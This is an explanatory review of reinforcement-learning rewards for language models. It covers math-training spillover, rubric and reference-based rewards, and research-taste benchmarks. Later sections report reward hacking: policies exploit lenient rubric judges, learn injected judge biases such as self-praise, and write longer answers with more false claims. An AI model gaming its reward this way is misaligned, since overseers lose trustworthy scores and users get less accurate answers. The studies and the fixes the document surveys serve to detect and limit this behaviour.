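*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that most had not carried their gains over to other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally carried over more than models fine-tuned on worked solutions, but the models also differed in size, data and architecture.

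Huan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same maths problems. They trained one version to imitate solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers.

| Average score | Starting model | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
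| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation made the model much worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, whereas reinforcement learning made it slightly better. This may be because reinforcement learning changed the model's output much less, as Huan and colleagues found when they measured the KL divergence (Section 1) between each trained model and the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, while imitation trains it to write like another model.

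The average overstates the gain in other reasoning, because much of that gain comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the starting model scored only 10.7. In a later study, the same starting model scored 54.3 on ACPBench, so the low score probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test more than an inability to plan. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, and imitation raised it by less than a point.

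In that later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused Huan and colleagues' maths problems and found a less encouraging pattern. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows scores on some of these benchmarks before and after maths training with GRPO.

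| Benchmark | Skill | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
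| WildGuardTest | Refusing the right requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The same training data had opposite effects on the two models' performance in science, planning and tool use. Gemma also gained little at maths, so it had less improvement to carry over to other tasks. Qwen became worse at following instructions and at deciding which requests to refuse, and a developer who tracked only its maths and coding scores would have missed both losses. Habits can also carry over between tasks, as the reward-seeking described in section 4 did.

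Training the same starting model on the same maths problems can have different side effects. On IFEval, Huan and colleagues' version of Qwen gained almost a point, while Cheng and colleagues' version lost nearly seven. The two versions also differed widely in maths, scoring 55.7 and 33.1 percent respectively on AIME 2024, and neither study shows which difference between the runs led to the different IFEval results.

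Adding 5,000 coding problems to the maths data improved Qwen's coding and planning, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2 percent. Its instruction-following score fell a little further, to 56.7.

In both studies, imitating worked solutions did more damage. In Cheng and colleagues' study, Qwen's IFEval score dropped to 22.0 after imitation, and it scored zero on a science test and on a test of spotting false statements. The zeros probably mean that the model stopped giving answers in a usable form, since it is unlikely to have lost all its scientific knowledge. Cheng and colleagues let these models reason at length but limited responses on the science test to 4,096 tokens, so some may have been cut off before they reached an answer. This is less likely on the false-statement test, where the limit was eight times as high.

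### Why a useful method can crowd out another

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how the same training can help with one task and hurt another. In their model, the policy first chooses a strategy z, such as searching through all the cases, and then carries it out. Training on problems x₁, x₂ and so on changes how often the policy chooses each strategy there. The change carries over to a new problem x′ according to how similar the policy's internal description of x′ is to its description of each training problem:

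$$\pi_t(z|x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z|x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z|x_i)}{\pi_0(z|x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

Here π₀ is the policy before training, π<sub>t</sub> is the policy at time t, and c measures the similarity. If c is 0, the training problem has no effect on the new one.

Suppose a model calculates an answer straight away half the time and asks for more information the other half. Training on a maths problem raises calculating to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, because the problem contains every fact the model needs. On a request for financial advice with a similarity of 0.5 to that problem, the odds of calculating rise from 1 to the square root of 9, or 3, so the model calculates 75 percent of the time. If good advice depended on asking about the person's savings first, the model would choose the right approach half as often as before.

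The account assumes that the policy's internal descriptions of problems stay fixed during training, which isn't true of a real network. It still fits the mixed results, because it predicts gains where the new task needs the strategies that training favoured and losses where it needs others. But nobody can reliably measure c in advance between a maths problem and a request for advice, so developers can't yet use the account to predict which skills a particular run will damage.

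Robert Kirk and colleagues found a similar narrowing with preference-based rewards in their 2024 paper *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with RLHF did better on prompts unlike those in training, but their outputs were much less varied.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar loss of variety with checkable rewards, though they measured variety in solution methods rather than wording. They took 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after maths training, and used a language model to group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the 16 answers used three methods before training and only one after.

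About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new methods, because a method the starting model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

A model that uses fewer methods can still solve more problems. On BoxNet, a planning task outside the training data, maths training raised Qwen's first-attempt success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. On AIME 2024, first-attempt accuracy more than doubled, but the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 percent. According to Cheng and colleagues, both outcomes can come from changing how often the model uses strategies it already had. Training helps when it favours a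 rare strategy that suits the task, and hurts when it suppresses one.

### Are frontier models improving evenly?

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones leading developers sell, and evidence about the largest models is less controlled. In June 2026, Toby Ord predicted that progress would level off at a lower point on tasks without automatic checks than on tasks with them.

Anthropic described much more uniform progress in the same month. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Fortune (2026) attributes the essay to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

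The essay's main evidence on open-ended work comes from Anthropic staff's coding sessions with Claude. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and changes in what staff asked for could also have affected the figure.

"Open-ended" here means that the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting. Nobody could have specified the fix beforehand, but anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Progress on such problems shows that models need less guidance, but it is little evidence of progress on goals with no agreed standard, such as good writing.

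Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's next step. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers. The rise is more informative, but with 129 cases it is only about twice as large as its uncertainty.

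Ord and Anthropic could both be right, since Ord predicted a ceiling and Anthropic described progress so far. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals and that its curves may eventually flatten, though it considers a stall unlikely. It claims that open-ended skills have improved along the same path as checkable ones, though they could still be at a lower level.

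A curve that hasn't bent yet is poor evidence about where it will end, as Cheng and colleagues show with their own training runs. They fitted two formulas to the scores, where C is the computing power used so far and R₀ is the starting score:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},\qquad R(C)=R_0+b\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first formula levels off at a ceiling, A. The second has no ceiling and gains the same amount each time the computing power doubles. Both formulas fitted the average scores almost perfectly over the first 200 training steps. When Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350, the maths-only run stayed closer to the second formula, while the run with maths and code flattened as the first predicted.

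For some skills, the early data were almost no help in estimating the ceiling. When Cheng and colleagues fitted the first formula to programming scores from the maths-only run, the best fit had a ceiling of 100 percent and put the halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths. If the ceiling is this uncertain within a single run, a trend across several generations of models, each trained differently, can't rule out the lower plateau that Ord expects.

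Progress can be hard to see on a task that is hard to verify. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests 12 models released over three years on one research-reproduction task. A detailed measure showed steady improvement long before the results became useful, while a pass-or-fail judgement would have shown no progress and then a sudden jump. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing for an automatic check to grade. This is only one task, but it suggests that when models seem to stagnate on open-ended work, the measure may sometimes be too crude to show their progress.

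### Choosing experiments

Research is a useful test of whether gains carry over because it combines goals that can be scored with choices that are hard to score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Models proposed experiments for eight AI research problems, such as selecting pretraining data, and a separate coding agent ran them. Every model used the same coding agent, so none could score well merely by being a better programmer.

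Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work on the same problems under the same conditions, and took the best human attempt at each one as their standard. They scored models by how much computing they needed:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

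The quality of the final results improved more slowly. Measured against the experts' scores, regardless of how long the models took, it doubled every 14.6 months and showed no sign of speeding up. The models' speed at reaching expert-level results has therefore improved faster than their ability to exceed them.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made these problems easy to verify, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes, so the problems don't test judgement when the goal is unclear. For four of the eight, they also made a version that hid the scores and didn't explain how the scoring worked.

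| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' multipliers. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with the score visible, and more than nine times as efficient with it hidden. So in this small test, removing the feedback lowered performance but didn't slow the improvement from one model to the next, which is close to the pattern Anthropic described. With only four problems, though, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the hidden-score figures understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't see it either.

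The models' experiments were competent but not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. Neither did the experts' solutions. The two groups differed more clearly in how they dealt with random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

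Opus 5.5's result may be a case of spillover. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet train directly for this skill, in which case it has improved as a by-product of other training. Developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm this, which was also a problem with Toner's example of Deep Research.

Models do less well when there is no score to aim for, even a hidden one. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models see 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the one in each pair that they think experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's choices 77 percent of the time, and *TASTE* reports that models do worse than that. One reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their choices, while the models had no chance to do so. The benchmark's creators accepted this and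 acknowledged that the researchers had agreed no more often than chance before the discussion. A model that scores badly may lack judgement, or it may just not share conclusions that one group reached by talking.

*rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments and predict their outcomes. It found that the agents were weak at judging their own proposals. It also cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier AI companies, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

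## Can vague goals become rewards without a person rating each answer?

Training on maths improves some open-ended skills and damages others, so developers have also looked for rewards that apply directly to open-ended work. People can't rate every response in a training run (section 3), so researchers have tried to do the difficult work in advance, by preparing a reference answer or a list of criteria for each prompt. A program or another model then scores each response against that answer or list.

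### Recognising the same answer in different words

The smallest change to checking against an answer key is to have a model compare each answer with the reference answer. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance, where answers are short but can be written in many ways. In one example, the reference answer is 4.9 J and a model answers 4.9 N·m. The two are equal, but a rule-based checker rejects the model's answer.

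Ma and colleagues collected questions with human-written answers from the web and had Google's Gemini attempt each one eight times. They dropped questions that Gemini always or never got right, leaving about 230,000. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to imitate Gemini's verdicts on whether answers were correct. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, generates brief reasoning, and outputs true or false.

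In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent and the new verifier accepted 78.7 percent. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent, so this test doesn't show how often the new verifier accepts wrong answers.

The benefit in training was much smaller than that gap suggests. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, when trained with the model verifier and 58.1 percent when trained with the rules. On maths, the scores were 50.4 and 50.0. Perhaps the Qwen model trained with the rules learned to write answers in forms the rules accept, as in section 4's example of fractions and decimals.

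A model verifier also takes up memory, and the policy can exploit it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the verifier and trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable. This matched or beat training with a verifier on several science, maths and general-knowledge tests. Both methods still need questions with one short answer, so they extend automatic checking to more subjects but not to essays or advice.

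### Rewards from example answers

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, extended the use of references to long answers. A language model reads an example answer, lists the key points, and picks out a few keywords for each. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with the example's. If K<sub>z</sub><sup>m</sup> is the sequence of keywords for point m in the example and K<sub>y</sub><sup>m</sup> the sequence in the response, the content score over M points is

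$$r_{\text{content}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(\text{length of }K_z^m,\ \text{length of }K_y^m)}$$

Suppose the keywords for treating a cold are "rest", "fluids", "paracetamol" and "doctor", in that order, and a response mentions fluids, rest and a doctor. At most two of the keywords appear in the right order, such as "rest" and "doctor", so the response scores 2/4, or 0.5. If there are several example answers, the score for each point comes from the best match. Small programs, also written by the language model, check style features such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

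Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and it averaged 39.8 across five open-ended tests. The model averaged 37.3 when trained with a Skywork reward model, 37.2 when a language model graded its answers against a checklist, and 38.5 after supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples. The scoring added less than 1 percent overhead compared with training on random rewards. About four-fifths of the lead over the reward model came from two tests of following explicit instructions, and the lead on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.8 points.

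Keywords are a crude measure of content. "See a doctor" and "there is no need to see a doctor" contain the same keyword, so a response could get full marks for content while giving the opposite advice. A good answer that takes a different approach from the examples would lose marks. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the examples, so the reward also favours answers that resemble that model's.

### A list of criteria for each prompt

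A rubric states what a good response to one prompt should contain or avoid, without prescribing the wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026, turned such lists into rewards for reinforcement learning. If criterion j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 when a judge model decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

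$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Rubric scoring is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an "implicit" version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table shows the rubric, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each category, and applies it to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains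 why and warns of the risk, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A, strict judge | A, lenient judge | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
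| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

Two of the criteria have two parts, and answer A, which is dangerous, meets only the first part of each. B wins easily if the judge gives no credit for partly met criteria, but A wins if the judge gives full credit.

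Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, Direct-Likert, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31 percent on a score of 20 would be about 6 points. The method had only a small lead over a second baseline, Reference-Likert, in which the judge was also given a reference answer.

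A further experiment on HealthBench prompts helps to separate the value of the reference from that of the rubric.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference added 12. The HealthBench figures may overstate the method's benefit because GPT-4o-mini also graded the main test, so a policy could have scored well by learning what this judge rates highly. The multiple-choice test avoids that problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

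Grading with a rubric can be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each. Judging the responses cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $0.40 for a human comparison (section 3). The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell.

Rubrics can also improve rewards for maths. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use them to penalise bad reasoning steps that lead to a correct answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 (section 4).

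### Making the question easier to grade

Applying one list of good qualities to every prompt gives poor results, though it would save a lot of work. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, found that a single general rubric left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Rubrics for individual questions worked better when the model writing them could search the web first, and better still when the researchers kept adding criteria during training. *QuRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) also took its criteria from the web, extracting them from articles relevant to each question.

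Because a specific rubric is hard to write for a broad question, *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the question as well. In one example, a user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When a model simply narrowed the question, the new version asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric required a figure attributed to that guideline. None of the four sampled answers met any of the six criteria, so GRPO would have given the model no training signal.

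QUBRIC extracts key points from the answers of several stronger models, then builds a scenario around one or two of them. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter's unusually high reading. A model then compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turns what the policy missed into criteria, such as ruling out natural causes. The four sampled answers differed on ten of the 13 new criteria. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which the policy's pass rate was between 20 and 50 percent.

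This training raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 71.0 to 76.5 on difficult Arena-Hard prompts and from 51.6 to 58.9 on creative writing. Training with rubrics for the original questions instead lowered the Arena-Hard score to 68.6. QUBRIC also improved the model's results by an average of 6.3 points on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, though each of those results comes from a single run. It works partly by making the goal less vague, since the powerlifter's case has a more definite answer than the user's question. The gain in creative writing suggests that practice on such cases can still help with looser tasks, although a language model judged the writing.

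### Showing the model where it went wrong

A rubric can do more than produce a total. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build interactive web applications, a task with many acceptable results. Their reward has stages. An application with invalid formatting or faulty source code scores 0, and one that would fail when run scores 0.1. Any other application scores

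$$R=0.2+0.8\,(1-P)$$

where P is the total penalty for the requirements it doesn't meet. With penalties of 0.25, for example, it would score 0.8.

Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage (section 1). Jin and colleagues have a language model identify the code that probably caused each fault. If the application did worse than the others in its group, the update penalises the suspect code three times as heavily as the rest. If it did better, the update reinforces the suspect code slightly less than the rest.

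| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Reward in stages | 33.00% |
| Reward in stages, with faults located | 41.25% |

Rewarding only perfect applications brought almost no improvement, probably because perfect ones were too rare. Giving partial credit helped, and locating the faults helped even more. But the pass rate for one category, software tools, fell from 31.6 to 24.1 percent. User interfaces also suit this method unusually well, because many of their faults have an identifiable cause in the code, while it would be harder to find the tokens responsible for a dull story.

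### Meeting more criteria with worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) work at Scale AI, the company that also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

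At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly satisfied by the policy, according to its training judge, that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't increase. The judges' most common mistake, as in the bicarbonate example, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

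Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models chose the trained version on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting version on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

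During training, responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubric's criteria may explain why. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent, so the easiest way to satisfy the rubric was to write more.

Frontier models rather than people rated overall quality in this comparison, and they may score long answers lower than patients or doctors would. Such a preference is less likely to explain the decline in factual correctness. Rubrics don't always lead to longer answers, since responses in the *Autorubric* run became a third shorter.

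### Exploiting a judge's taste

Judges can also have preferences that aren't in the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added such preferences on purpose to study how a policy discovers them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The policy's reward was an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers could then track the ordinary score separately.

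The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the preferred words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It exploited features sooner if they had often appeared in good answers early in training, as section 4's selection equation would predict. In the two experiments without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find.

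On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a model that learned self-praise from instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge on that test has some of the same biases. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so the experiments show how exploitation can develop rather than how often it happens with ordinary judges.

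### How much do repairs help?

The most obvious fix is a better judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 with the weaker one. In science it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. The stronger judge costs more to run.

Another option is to stop training before exploitation takes over. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the policy learned what the rubric required. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

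In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of its criteria at each step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then doesn't earn a reward every time. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

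| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score 10 points higher than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs a trusted judge to find that point. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so these results can't show whether dropout helps with qualities that the rubrics omit.

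Adding those qualities to the rubric would address the cause, but is hard to automate. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about common mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing faulty criteria before training. Developers could combine this with dropout.

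### What people still decide

People no longer have to write every criterion, but their expertise is still needed. In the HealthBench experiment above, model-written rubrics worked as well as the physicians' when the model could see a reference answer, but less well when it couldn't. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists wrote the rubrics for travel planning and research, following a handbook that required each criterion to make a single checkable claim. Jin and colleagues wrote general rules and priorities, and a language model applied them to each task. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those from three language models.

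Somebody also has to set the weights. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the category labels that determined the weights didn't lower the score, which was 38.8 percent without the labels and 37.2 percent with them. But a weight can change which answer wins on an individual question. In the leaflet example from section 2, answer B would win under the lenient judge, by 0.57 to 0.43, if the criterion for the safe bicarbonate dose had a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.0.

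Choosing a judge model means deciding whether false passes or false fails are more acceptable. Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts from each of five judge models. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them 86 percent of the time and Qwen3-235B 83 percent. Claude wrongly passed one response and wrongly failed 13, while Qwen wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one. By Section 4's argument about repeatable errors, Claude would be the better judge for training because it is stricter and a policy can learn to exploit false passes, but Zhang and colleagues trained with Qwen. The people checking could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

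Rubric criteria vary in how much they leave to the judge. "Explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding" states the fact to look for, whereas "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" requires the judge to work out what is accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that different judge models agreed more often on criteria of the first kind, although they had only 59 examples of the second. Putting the facts in the rubric makes grading more consistent, but a mistake by the rubric's writer then affects the grading of every response.

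### How different is this from RLHF?

A rubric states the reasons for preferring an answer, which a reward model has to infer from people's choices. A developer can therefore read the criteria, change one and continue training without buying new labels. Rubric scores also preserve more information than a choice between two responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two responses' scores determine which should win, but the winner alone doesn't show which criteria each response met.

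The difference is smaller in practice. Lambert classes rubrics as AI feedback, along with the model-written preferences that DeepSeek used for R1. In the implicit method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge decides how much each criterion matters and gives one overall score, as a reward model does. Some systems also use preference labels. *EvoRubric* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which uses them to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them. Its criteria are readable, but what counts as a good criterion still depends on which answers the labels favour.

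## Where is human feedback still necessary?

Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that verifiable rewards complement RLHF but don't replace it, and that RLHF "remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks". Yet the rubrics and model judges in section 8 handle many such tasks without a person rating each answer. Whether these two facts conflict depends on what "necessary" means. It can stand for three different claims:

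- **Human comparisons are necessary.** People must look at individual responses and choose the better one.
- **A learned preference score is necessary.** Training needs a score from a model that has learned what people like, whoever or whatever labelled its data.
- **Human standards are necessary.** People must decide what counts as a good response.

DeepSeek had a model choose between answers instead of asking people to compare them, but it still used a learned preference score. A developer who rewards only passing tests uses neither human comparisons nor a learned score, but someone still has to decide what the tests require.

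### A request for help with a resignation letter

Suppose a dental receptionist asks a model for a resignation letter of under 150 words. The receptionist gives the manager's name and a leaving date, and says that they have worked there for four years and that the past few months have been awful.

| Part of the task | What an automatic check can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The letter has fewer than 150 words | Whether three lines would seem cold after four years |
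| Facts | The name, date and length of service match the request | Which facts belong in the letter |
| Format | It has a greeting, a clear statement of resignation and a signature | Whether a less formal note would suit a small practice |
| Tone | It contains no rude words | Whether it sounds sincere, bitter or stiff |
| Prudence | It makes no threats | Whether mentioning the awful months would help or harm the writer |
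| What the writer wants | Very little, because the request doesn't say | Whether the writer hopes for a good reference, an apology or a quick exit |

One resignation letter might thank the manager and wish the practice well, while another might add, "I hope you treat my replacement better." Both could pass every check on length, facts and format, and so score 1. If every attempt in a GRPO group passed, training would not favour the tactful letters.

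A rubric could add the criterion "does not criticise the employer". That would suit most people, since a future employer may ask the manager for a reference. But someone who plans to make a legal complaint may need the letter to state why they left, and the criterion would then penalise the letter they need. The model could ask about this first, or write a neutral letter and offer to change it. Choosing between those two approaches is another judgement that the checks don't cover.

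Some graders try to separate these kinds of task. In *CARE-RL* (2026), a model reads each prompt and chooses how to grade the responses. Its instructions recommend a rubric when it can check the requirements more or less independently, and an overall judgement for open-ended prompts that don't divide up naturally. The resignation letter fits both descriptions, because the model can check the word limit separately but has to judge the tone from the whole letter.

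### What automatic checks leave out

Programs can measure some of what makes a conversation pleasant. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek used a program to reward it for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

Counting words can't show whether a reply is warm, patronising or dull. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, warns that training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. The model's developers therefore included responses by human experts as examples of good style. The experts gave human input by writing answers instead of comparing them.

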